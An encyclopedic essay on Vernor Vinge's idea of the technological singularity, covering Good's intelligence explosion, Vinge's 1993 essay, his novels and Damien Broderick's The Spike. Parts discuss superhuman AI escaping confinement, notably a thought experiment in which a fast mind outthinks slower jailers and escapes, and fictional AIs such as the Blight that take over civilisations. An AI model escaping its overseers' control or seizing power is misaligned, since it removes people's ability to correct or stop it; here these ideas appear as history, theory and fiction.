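# Vernor Vinge's Technological Singularity in Fiction, Popular Books and Forecasting

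## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people create minds more intelligent than their own, and those minds then change the world in ways nobody could foresee. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its name and its best-known form in a 1983 magazine column and a 1993 essay. Other writers have since taken it up, sometimes under other names. The Australian author Damien Broderick, for example, called it the Spike in a 1997 book.

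Vinge (1944–2024) earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000 to write full-time. His novels and novellas won five Hugo Awards, among the top prizes in science fiction. He wrote about the subject from the start of his career. The hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to a human level by linking his brain to a computer.

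### From von Neumann to the Omni column

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and worked on the first electronic computers, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam reports this in a single sentence, which is weak evidence for a theory of history, and he does not present it as one. He does not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word, and the correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1957) shows that he wrote the first draft of the memoir in haste to meet a deadline.

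Seven years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) offered an actual argument. It opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Irving John Good, a British statistician, spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of neurons might carry meaning, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. People remember a much shorter passage, which Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Roughly paraphrased, an ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent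 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.

The first inference follows from the definition, because a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. The explosion also requires the next improvement to be about as easy for each new machine as the last one was, which the definition does not guarantee. Later writers call the process recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design and the improved system does so again. Good also touched on a theme that Vinge later developed, the difficulty of predicting what such machines would do. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they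 will devise?"

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said it occurred to him there that a machine of human-equivalent intelligence would very soon make things very different. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, and the outcome would be in some sense unknowable to them. He wrote up the idea in about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls that column his "first in-print fling" at the subject. He told readers that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The column is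 still the earliest example of this sense of the word in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, whose editors are asking for an older one.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge gave the full statement ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. He published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), in the *Whole Earth Review* that winter. The reprint, under the same title (Vinge, 2013), includes notes he added in 2003. The abstract predicts that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

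Superhuman intelligence means a mind, artificial or enhanced, that far exceeds the best human minds, and Vinge begins with four ways in which science might produce one:

- Researchers may build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
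- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge remarks that most of the controversy about computers concerns whether anyone can build a machine equal to a human. If so, he sees little doubt that more intelligent machines will follow shortly. He does not argue for this step, and not everyone accepts it. In a 1998 exchange between Vinge and a group of critics, the philosopher Max More found human-level machines fairly plausible but superhuman ones a much more remote prospect.

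Vinge groups networks and interfaces under intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intelligence through computers, networks or direct links to the brain. He thought IA was very likely an easier route than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on ourselves should be simpler than working out what we are and then making a machine that is all of that. He thought the process was already under way in 1993, and guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. His suggestions for further research included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and connections to the optic nerve that might carry around a megabit per second. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of all the projects on his list. So the singularity in Vinge's sense does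 not require AI, although many later accounts treat the two as one subject. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) described it as technology with which we could "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. By then he had added another path, "Digital Gaia", in which networked sensors and processors fill the physical world until it all behaves intelligently.

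Computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and from that trend Vinge inferred that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how far hardware still had to go. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge did not think hardware alone would be enough. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so that thinking machines would come only when the hardware was already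 well beyond the brain.

Vinge also counted the variety of routes as a reason for confidence. That is reasonable up to a point, since one research programme could fail without stopping the others. But all four routes depend on hardware, so a long stall in computing would set them all back. He says in the essay that the first three depend in large part on better hardware, and adds in his 2003 notes that the biological route does too, indirectly.

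Vinge uses evolution to explain why superhuman minds would cause a break in history rather than just a richer or busier world. Animals can adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection has to test each variation on living creatures. Humans can imagine what would happen if they did something and reject bad ideas without acting on them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He concludes that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would begin an age as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

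Vinge's analogy gives good grounds for expecting very rapid progress, but weaker grounds for expecting incomprehensible progress. Human foresight was a new method, whereas running the same what-ifs faster only speeds up an old one. For incomprehensible progress, Vinge needs minds of a different kind, which he introduces later.

The last step in Vinge's argument is runaway progress. When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up, and Vinge sees no reason why it would not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably arrive within the next century. The triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible, who thought they were only adjusting some parameters. Vinge says he can describe the world a month or two later, or a day or two, only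 by analogy to the rise of humankind. The rest of the essay discusses whether anyone could prevent or confine such minds (he thought not) and what signs would show that the singularity was not coming.

### Where he parted from von Neumann and Good

Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary technical progress, only faster. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he writes, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and he cites the biologist Gunther Stent, who in 1969 had predicted a golden age that was also an end of progress. In the 1998 exchange, Vinge agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, would not bring about a singularity without superintelligence, because the tools and design problems would grow so complex that progress would level off. Bostrom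 had also spoken of "verticality", a near-vertical rise in the rate of progress. Vinge called this just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, so rapid progress alone would not be a singularity in his sense.

Vinge's disagreement with Good is about the relation between people and the machine. He thought Good had captured the runaway growth in intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine like Good's would no more be a tool of people than people are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This is a little hard on Good, whose proviso that the machine be docile shows that he saw the difficulty. The comparison also omits the fact that rabbits did not design people and had no chance to influence how they turned out. Vinge comes close to conceding this later, when he writes that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial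 conditions. But he shifted the emphasis, because Good had presented control as a condition for a great benefit and Vinge expected that condition not to be met.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge draws the distinction on which the strangeness depends almost in passing, while arguing that confinement would not work. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get through a year of thought in about half a minute of the masters' time, and over some years of thinking would surely find a way out. Vinge calls this kind of mind, which is human but runs faster, "weak superhumanity". He adds that it would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years of its own. He does not explain why there, but a later passage suggests a reason. It says that a mind that stays at the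 same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

Strong superhumanity would be a mind of a greater kind, and Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. At the prisoner's rate, those years would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would presumably have far more experience but still no human insight. Likewise, if some mind exceeded ours as ours exceeds a dog's, more time or speed would not turn a human mind into that kind of mind.

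The original text adds in parentheses that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed. The *Whole Earth Review* version omits this aside, which links weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind that could redesign itself would have a great deal of time to do so, and might become strongly superhuman.

The dog example shows convincingly that a faster mind is not the same as a different kind of mind, and that dogs and people differ greatly in kind. It does not show that another such step lies above us. Vinge says it is hard to state precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. In his best attempt, he describes minds that would exchange thoughts at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might also copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to fit the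 problem. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak form, but that the strong form was the better guide to what would come.

### Takeoff, uploading and the posthuman

A takeoff is the passage from human-level intelligence to far greater intelligence. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, and a soft one takes years or decades. In *Singularity*, a mailing list post, Vinge sorted the possible futures for planning purposes into these two and a third in which no singularity happens, or none that anyone can recognise. His estimates of how long each takeoff would last varied. In his 2003 notes, he gave a few hundred hours for a hard takeoff and decades, perhaps more than a century, for a soft one. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, gave a few hours or days for a hard takeoff and years for a soft one. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change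 2005, September 2005*, said that a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours "without obvious precursors", and that people might dispute when a soft one had begun and ended.

The exact numbers matter less than whether people have time to respond. Vinge likened a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning, while a soft one would leave room for thought and experiment. In the 1998 exchange, he said he expected the transition to be very fast but hoped it would be slow. The definition of the singularity requires that superhuman minds appear but does not specify how long that takes.

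Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer and running it there. Vinge did not include it among the four routes he listed in 1993, but in 2010 he counted it among the human-centred possibilities that enthusiasts had concentrated on over the previous twenty years. An uploaded person on a fast enough computer would be a clear case of weak superhumanity, because it would be the same mind with far more time to think.

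"Posthuman" describes a being descended from humans or made by them, with abilities far beyond theirs. Vinge mostly uses the word for the era in which such beings dominate, as in the "Post-Human" of his subtitle. The word does not imply that humans have died out. He considers both human extinction and a benign world in which unaltered people live on among much greater minds as possible outcomes.

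### Why he chose the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/*x* has one at zero, where its values grow without limit. A singularity can also occur where the value is finite. The absolute value of *x*, which is *x* with any minus sign removed, equals zero at zero, but its graph has a sharp corner there and therefore no slope. The "essential singularity" of Ulam's memoir is a technical term for a more extreme kind. Arbitrarily close to such a point, a function comes as near as one likes to every possible value, so knowing *x* approximately gives no idea of what the function's value will be. Nobody can now tell whether von Neumann intended this meaning or was only talking as mathematicians do.

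Physicists use the word "singularity" chiefly in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In this theory, the curvature of space-time becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole, and the equations no longer predict anything. A surface called the horizon surrounds the centre, and no signal from inside it can get out. The *Omni* column uses the centre as its image, but the property Vinge wanted, that nobody outside can see in, strictly belongs to the horizon.

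Vinge told Broderick in 1998 that he had borrowed the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He accepted that he had partly meant a "prediction horizon", the point in the future past which present observers cannot usefully predict. He did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and he thought the name's greatest weakness was that it suggests this. The 1993 essay describes the runaway as "exponential", and an exponential curve has no singularity, since it is smooth and finite at every date. Some growth curves do reach infinity at a definite time, and in 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette published a paper on such curves in world population and economic indices. Vinge put the paper on his reading list for the September 2005 talk, commenting that it came upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

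On this reading, the singularity is relative to the predictor, because the models that fail are human ones. A posthuman looking back might see an orderly sequence of events. Vinge noted in 2010 that many enthusiasts favoured intelligence amplification because people who grew steadily more intelligent might find the transition as easy to follow as past technological revolutions.

Vinge's wording changed on how completely the models fail. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he called his claim "very narrow" and then said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Three years later, in response to critics, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than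 advances of the past". He admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger version, but said he still found the milder one very credible.

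## How did Vinge's own fiction handle minds beyond ours?

The limits of human understanding were also a practical problem for Vinge as a novelist, because an author cannot write down the thoughts of a mind greater than his own without thinking them first. In the 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that almost all his science fiction had dealt with the singularity. He handled the problem differently in each of the five works below, and in each he conceded something different about how well people could understand greater minds.

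### The opaque wall

An author can still spend a week on a reply that his character gives at once, and like a detective writer he can start from the solution and plant the clues afterwards. These methods can make up for the speed of a weakly superhuman mind, but they do not help him portray a strongly superhuman one.

Vinge ran into the difficulty of portraying minds beyond ours when he was a teenager. He wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, his last year at high school, and the magazine *Analog* published it four years later. The chimpanzee in the story mostly wants to read. Out of curiosity he uses his computer link to look through secret files, memorises the secrets of the United States, and runs away when his keepers find out. They catch him, but as a reviewer for NESFA, the New England Science Fiction Association, points out, the technology has made a chimpanzee a match for the best the country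 can offer. That raises the question of what it would do for a person. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (Hugo Book Club Blog, 2024) quotes Vinge as later saying that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

Early in his career, Vinge tried to go further by proposing a story about a human with amplified intelligence to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Vinge recalled Campbell's reply in a collection of his stories, and a Lifeboat Foundation post repeats it: "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell's claim that nobody could write the story is too strong, because anyone can write about an amplified human as other people see him. It is much harder to dispute that nobody can write from the amplified human's point of view, and Vinge's later books mostly respect that limit.

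Vinge thought other writers had the same trouble. In his 1983 *Omni* column, he wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out specifically what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires had once seemed a posthuman domain, and now even interplanetary ones did. The wall is evidence of what novelists felt able to imagine, not of whether the future is in fact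 unknowable.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge added that one could sort space adventures by how their authors dealt with the plausibility of superhuman machines. Writers had "a bag of tricks" for denying that such machines were possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. Several of his own books use such tricks.

### A human mind enlarged: "True Names"

"True Names" (1981), the novella that established Vinge's reputation, is about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world under assumed identities. They guard their real names, because anyone who learns one can reach its owner in the physical world. Government agents discover the real name of Roger Pollack, who calls himself Mr. Slippery, and force him to investigate the Mailman, a newcomer who seems to be taking over the world's computer systems. The Mailman answers only after long delays.

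The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the threat, the Mailman, as a possibly paranormal or demented colleague of the hackers, while Salon (1999) describes it as a malign artificial intelligence. The characters are unsure what it is for most of the story. They finally learn that it grew out of a security program that a government project had left running, and that it was slow because it could not imitate a person at normal speed. The 1993 essay similarly mentions, as a far-fetched possibility, that a builder willing to give up speed might get a human-equivalent mind out of weaker hardware.

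To fight the Mailman, Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, take over much of the world's computing capacity, and they briefly far exceed any other human. Vinge describes this mainly as being able to perceive and attend to vastly more at once. Afterwards they give up the capacity, and Pollack returns to an ordinary mind with a sense of what he has lost.

The enlarged Pollack still has Pollack's motives and fears, and readers can follow him because they can imagine seeing more than they do now. The story therefore shows only that a greater mind is intelligible while it is still a person with expanded abilities. The last scene goes a little further, revealing that Erythrina is an old woman who is gradually transferring her personality into the network and expects to live on there after her body dies. Vinge ends the story before readers can meet whatever she becomes.

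### After everyone has gone: *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge's next novel, *The Peace War* (1984), nearly follows the recipe in the *Omni* column. Scientists invent the bobble, an impenetrable sphere inside which time stops, and use it to shut away the world's armies and governments. War and plagues follow. The inventors' Peace Authority suppresses advanced technology for decades, so the reader can still understand the world of the mid-twenty-first century.

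In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), nobody holds the singularity back, and it seems to happen while the characters are absent. A bobble is a one-way time machine whose occupants come out years or ages later without having aged. People who were inside bobbles during the twenty-third century came out to find everyone else gone. About fifty million years later, a few hundred survivors are trying to restart civilisation. Somebody sabotages their latest jump into the future so that it leaves one of their leaders, Marta Korolev, outside, and she lives alone on an empty Earth until she dies. Wil Brierson, a detective from an earlier century, has to find out who did it.

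The survivors argue over where humanity went. One thinks aliens wiped it out, another that it destroyed itself, and another that the Second Coming took place. Tunç Blumenthal, who entered his bobble later than the others, thinks people became something else. The survivors left their own times at different dates, and those who left later own far more powerful machines. Brierson can therefore see progress speeding up until the last few years, after which the record stops.

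Vinge claims less understanding of greater minds in this work than in the other four. No such mind appears, and even a witness from the final years can only guess at what happened. Vinge clearly favours Blumenthal's explanation, but no character can confirm it, because an empty Earth would look much the same if something had killed everyone. The detective can solve only the murder, which has entirely human motives.

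### Intelligence by region: *A Fire Upon the Deep*

Keeping the singularity offstage works for one book, but it rules out most of what readers want from a story about space. In *Vernor Vinge*, a page on the website of the shared fictional universe Orion's Arm, Michael LaTorra attributes Vinge's severe writer's block in the late 1980s and early 1990s to his belief that nobody could imagine history after the singularity. Vinge seems to have found a way out early in that period. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, he recalls that he had worked out most of the setting before he wrote the novella "The Blabber" over the winter break of 1987–88.

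He solved this by making the possible level of intelligence depend on location in the galaxy, which he divides into four concentric Zones of Thought. Characters say "up" for away from the core and "down" for towards it.

| Zone | Position | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | The galactic core | Almost no intelligence. People and computers get more stupid as they approach. |
| Slow Zone | Around the Depths, including Earth | Human-level thought and limited AI. Nothing travels faster than light. |
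| Beyond | The outer galaxy | Conscious and even superhuman AI, and travel faster than light. Innumerable civilisations live here. |
| Transcend | Outermost | Intelligence that approaches the godlike. The Powers live here. |

Conditions also vary within a zone. At the bottom of the Beyond, a starship can cover only about one light-year a day. A machine from higher up works badly or fails when its owner takes it lower.

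The Powers are the superhuman minds of the Transcend. Clute (2020), in an introduction to a new edition of the novel, calls them gods "or creatures we easily confuse with gods", and notes that whole civilisations from the upper Beyond often transcend and so disappear from the story. Singularities therefore happen repeatedly in this galaxy without ending history for everyone else. Vinge keeps the idea of a singularity and drops only the assumption that it must happen to the characters he wants to write about.

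The plot begins when researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the Beyond, set up a laboratory just inside the Transcend to open an archive about five billion years old. They hope its secrets will make their people rich. They follow its instructions and build a computer network, which becomes a Power that other civilisations come to call the Blight. It kills the researchers still at the laboratory, then absorbs whole civilisations and uses their populations as puppets.

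One ship escapes, carrying a family and a possible antidote called Countermeasure, and lands on a primitive planet at the bottom of the Beyond. Some of the inhabitants kill the adults, and the two children end up with rival factions. A second ship sets out to rescue the children and recover the cargo. Its crew is the human librarian Ravna Bergsndot, two plantlike aliens called Skroderiders, and Pham Nuwen, a starship trader from the Slow Zone whom a Power has partly rebuilt for its own purposes.

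The zones let human-scale characters take part in this contest. In the Transcend, the Blight would defeat them in a fraction of a second. But the rescue takes them down to the bottom of the Beyond, where the Blight has to act through fleets and agents that cannot think as it does. Ravna's ship also gets worse as it descends, so the chase weakens both sides. Clute sees a precedent for the zones in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system leaves a region of space that has always dulled human minds.

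The device has no basis in known physics. Vinge asked his test readers whether the connection between the zones, intelligence and faster-than-light travel was plausible, and one replied that it was not really plausible yet.

#### How Vinge portrays the Blight

The book's prologue describes the birth of the Blight, a hard takeoff told mostly from outside. Vinge (1992) begins it with an apology for the narrator: "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." The reader first overhears two fragments of software, which began as copies of two of the researchers and still half remember being human. To them, even the shadow of the new mind is like a god hunting for small animals. As the Blight nears its full power, each hour, and later each second, is as long to it as all the time before. When it finally acts, five or ten seconds bring "more change than ten thousand years of a human civilization".

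Vinge could not keep the whole prologue outside the Blight's mind. In a note in the annotated manuscript, he wrote, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" (PoV is point of view). For a few pages the reader shares the Blight's viewpoint, which is surprisingly easy to follow. Vinge warns that its feelings are both more and less than human ones, then lists them as elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief. The Blight also makes a mistake. It finds, almost too late, an inventory record showing that the fugitives loaded a data container onto one of their ships a hundred hours earlier. It then discovers that it has had blind spots from the beginning, and that the humans did not put them there. Another superhuman designer had created them, which is why people can deceive the Blight.

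Later in the book, Vinge shows the results of the Blight's plans without its reasoning. The Skroderiders depend on wheeled carts for mobility and short-term memory. Someone made the carts for their ancestors billions of years ago, and late in the novel Ravna and Pham learn that the carts let the Blight control their riders. The reader sees what the trap does without having to follow the thinking of a mind that prepared it billions of years ahead.

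Vinge recalls that the half of the book set on the primitive planet "went smoothly right from the start", while Ravna's half was "enormously difficult". He abandoned one version after writing a good part of it. Pham Nuwen helped solve the problem by giving Vinge a direct witness to the Slow Zone, the Depths and the nature of the Powers. Pham grew up among swords and castles until interstellar traders took him away at thirteen. Much later he joined an expedition that headed for the core in search of older and wiser races, which was exactly the wrong direction. Both the ships' computers and the crews failed. Pham remembers "staggering around at about IQ 60" and tinkering with the life support system, which probably killed them all.

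Pham's story lets readers view a difference in intelligence from above, because they can see what is wrong with the expedition's plan when the crew, whose minds are failing, cannot. Vinge then invites readers to suppose that the Powers see people in the same way. Pham's career supports this less well than it first appears to. He has made two enormous leaps, from a medieval castle to a starship and from the Slow Zone to the Beyond, and both times he learned his way around fairly quickly. But those leaps only gave him better tools and more knowledge, while a leap into the Transcend would require a different mind.

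The Tines, the natives of the primitive planet, are Vinge's most original answer to the problem. Each Tine is a pack of up to eight doglike animals that share their thoughts by sound and together form one person. When a pack loses a member or takes in another, its personality changes. In his 1993 essay, Vinge attributes a similarly changeable self to strongly superhuman minds. Because the Tines have human-level intelligence, he can show how strange such a self would be without writing a character smarter than himself.

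In the book, Countermeasure defeats the Blight by changing the zones themselves, not by anyone outthinking it. The Slow Zone surges outwards and swallows the Blight, along with a large part of the civilised Beyond. In the mailing list post *Zones of Thought*, Crosby quotes Pham's realisation as he dies that something "beyond the Powers" designed Countermeasure. The Powers are already too advanced for readers to understand, and Vinge puts another mind they can't understand beyond them.

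On balance, humans can understand superhuman minds much better in *A Fire Upon the Deep* than in *Marooned in Realtime*. People cannot follow how a Power reasons, but they can tell what it wants, whether it is hostile and roughly what it will do next. LaTorra observes that the struggle between good and evil continues even in the Transcend. Vinge's theory may not justify making the Powers this understandable, but a novel with a villain could hardly avoid it.

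### A world where strong AI never comes: *A Deepness in the Sky*

The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place tens of thousands of years earlier and entirely within the Slow Zone. Two human fleets reach a star that regularly goes dark, where spiderlike aliens are just entering an age of technology. One fleet belongs to the Qeng Ho, the traders among whom Pham Nuwen made his career, and the other to the Emergents, an authoritarian society. They fight, both sides suffer crippling losses, and the survivors have to wait together until the aliens' industry is advanced enough to repair the human ships.

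Humans in this novel have travelled between the stars for thousands of years, and they have never built a machine with superhuman intelligence. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) gives the book as an example of how the singularity might fail to happen. He had proposed a half-serious law in his 2003 notes, according to which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

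effectiveness of software ∝ log(effectiveness of hardware)

Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to what software could do, so a millionfold improvement would add only six times that amount. Engineers would eventually lack the software to design radically better hardware. Vinge expected people in such a world to live with layers of programs built up over thousands of years and to need "software archeology" to make sense of them. Qeng Ho programmers do this kind of work.

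Readers of the earlier novel know another explanation. The characters live in the Slow Zone, where strong AI cannot exist, but they don't know this. From inside the Zone, they cannot tell whether strong AI is impossible everywhere or only in their part of the galaxy. There are hints, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that the star's properties suggest an artefact from the Beyond. After long failure, the characters have concluded that such minds are impossible, which is true everywhere they have been but not throughout the universe.

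As a substitute for AI, the Emergents use a virus to alter people's brain chemistry and make them obsessive specialists, a condition they call Focus. Trixia Bonsol becomes a translator who cares about almost nothing except the aliens' languages and serves her masters as a component of a larger system. In his 1993 essay, Vinge had similarly thought that posthuman systems might contain humanlike parts so single-minded that people today would consider them mentally ill. In the novel, people do this to one another without superhuman help. At the end Trixia chooses to stay Focused, which the Hugo Book Club Blog reads as a defence of her right to her own kind of consciousness.

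This setting avoids the question of how to handle greater minds by excluding them. It lets Vinge write the interstellar adventure he had called impossible in 1983, but it requires assuming that the most important prediction in his essays does not come true, or at least not here.

### The years just before: *Rainbows End*

Another way to avoid depicting minds beyond ours is to set a story before the Singularity, but that had become harder too. Vinge told Salon in 1999 that a writer in the early 1960s could easily have ideas that took twenty or thirty years to come true, but that it was now very hard to keep up. *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in 2025, only nineteen years after it was published. He told Locus that it was "an entirely straightforward extrapolation" of trends that were still going strong.

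The hero, Robert Gu, is a celebrated poet whose Alzheimer's disease doctors have successfully treated. He has to go back to school with teenagers to learn to use the wearable computers that everyone else takes for granted. These computers overlay digital images on the physical world and let people work in temporary teams with strangers. Vinge presents this intelligence amplification as part of ordinary life. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006) quotes his dedication of the book to the "Internet-based cognitive tools", such as Wikipedia and Google, that were already changing people's lives.

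Gu gets caught up in a conspiracy over mind-control technology. The conspirators have hired an online agent who appears as a rabbit and proves far more capable than they expected. They begin to suspect that Rabbit is an artificial intelligence, but the novel never settles the matter. Readers know Rabbit almost entirely from its dealings with people, as they knew the Mailman a quarter of a century earlier, but Vinge did explain what the Mailman was. The book suggests that people might do business with a greater mind for some time without being sure it existed.

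Vinge said that *Rainbows End* badly needed a sequel, and that waiting ten years to write it might help because he would have more time to think. He never published one. His last novel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), returned to the Tines and their planet at the bottom of the Beyond.

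## What does Damien Broderick argue in The Spike?

Vinge set out the singularity in a column, an essay and a series of talks, none of them long. Damien Broderick (1944–2025), an Australian novelist and critic, wrote a whole book about the idea for general readers. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Broderick, Damien*, he sold his first story at twenty and later earned a doctorate in the semiotics of fiction, science and science fiction. Rich Horton, in the Black Gate obituary *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), thinks Broderick coined the term "virtual reality" in his 1982 novel *The Judas Mandala*, and mentions his interest in very speculative science, including paranormal powers.

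*The Spike* came out in Australia in 1997 with the subtitle *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. The revised American edition of 2001 changed the subtitle to *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*.

### The curve

Broderick preferred "Spike" to "singularity" because of how the graph looks. In an opening-chapter passage that the bookseller ValoreBooks reprints, he asks readers to picture a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. Ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold, and twenty multiply it more than a millionfold. The eleventh doubling takes no longer than the first but adds about a thousand times as much.

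The picture can mislead, because an exponential curve looks nearly flat and then shoots up just before the end of the graph, whether the graph ends in 1900 or 2000. To show that our own time is special, Broderick needs a reason for growth itself to change, and like Vinge he finds it in machines that design better machines.

Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, takes a more detailed version of this from Daniel Clemmensen, a systems expert. Clemmensen thinks progress grows exponentially between thresholds such as the invention of printing, and that each threshold raises the rate. He expects one threshold to differ from all the earlier ones, because whoever crosses it will be able to produce the equivalent of further thresholds in rapid succession, making the curve "hyper-exponential". He admits that this is not a mathematical singularity and that he means the whole scheme as an analogy.

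Broderick is wary of extrapolating from curves. He warns that trends become less reliable the further anyone projects them, and calls extending one into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith". He also wonders why measurements of computing power should fit an exponential curve so neatly if each new chip depends on a separate invention. His answer is that an exponential is the next simplest curve to try after a straight line. A better reason is the commercial pressure on every chip maker to take the next step, which he describes in the same passage.

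Broderick cites the largest known prime number as evidence that computing power is still growing as fast as ever. In 1951 an early computer found one with 79 digits. The record reached 378,632 digits in September 1996, 909,525 in January 1998 and over two million by June 1999, years ahead of expectations. Broderick concludes that the trend is speeding up. But the later records came from a project that anyone with a computer could join, so they partly reflect how many volunteers took part. He also says that going from one million digits to two million is far more shocking than it sounds, because the number itself becomes astronomically larger. However, the work of testing a number depends on how many digits it has, so the digit count is a better measure than the size of the number.

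Broderick scores ideas on a half-joking scale of "bogosity" rather than giving odds. Bogosity is his word for the amount of wishful thinking and trickery in an idea. The flat Earth theory gets ten, cold fusion about nine, and evolution and quantum theory zero. The supposed rise of science towards superhuman minds gets a five "for the moment". So do parapsychology and the near-term prospects of nanotechnology, although he says many scientists would score parapsychology close to nine and nanotechnology only a little lower. Because he is so open-minded about parapsychology, his five for the rise towards superhuman minds is not much of an endorsement.

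### The technologies

Broderick expects several lines of research to converge. Computing and brain science would lead to machines more intelligent than people. Molecular nanotechnology would let people assemble anything from food to building materials out of microscopic components. People might also escape ageing and disease. According to Macmillan's summary of *The Spike*, they could do this by uploading their minds into machines or by transforming their bodies to stay healthy indefinitely.

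Publishers Weekly's review of *The Spike* describes some of the book's more everyday examples. "Smart paint" would change colour on command and turn light into electricity when nobody was in the room. "Santa Claus machines" would build teacups, washing machines, cars or starships from abundant materials. Broderick also discusses freezing terminally ill people in the hope that later doctors could revive them.

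Nanotechnology matters more to Broderick than to Vinge, who did not expect it to bring about a singularity without superhuman intelligence. Broderick suggests that AI might in turn require nanotechnology, or a complete command of biology from DNA upwards. John K. Clark (1997), in the mailing list post *The Spike*, called the book the best popular account of nanotechnology since Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced the subject to the public. The 2003 German translation, listed in AustLit's *The Spike*, is titled *Die molekulare Manufaktur*, roughly "molecular manufacturing".

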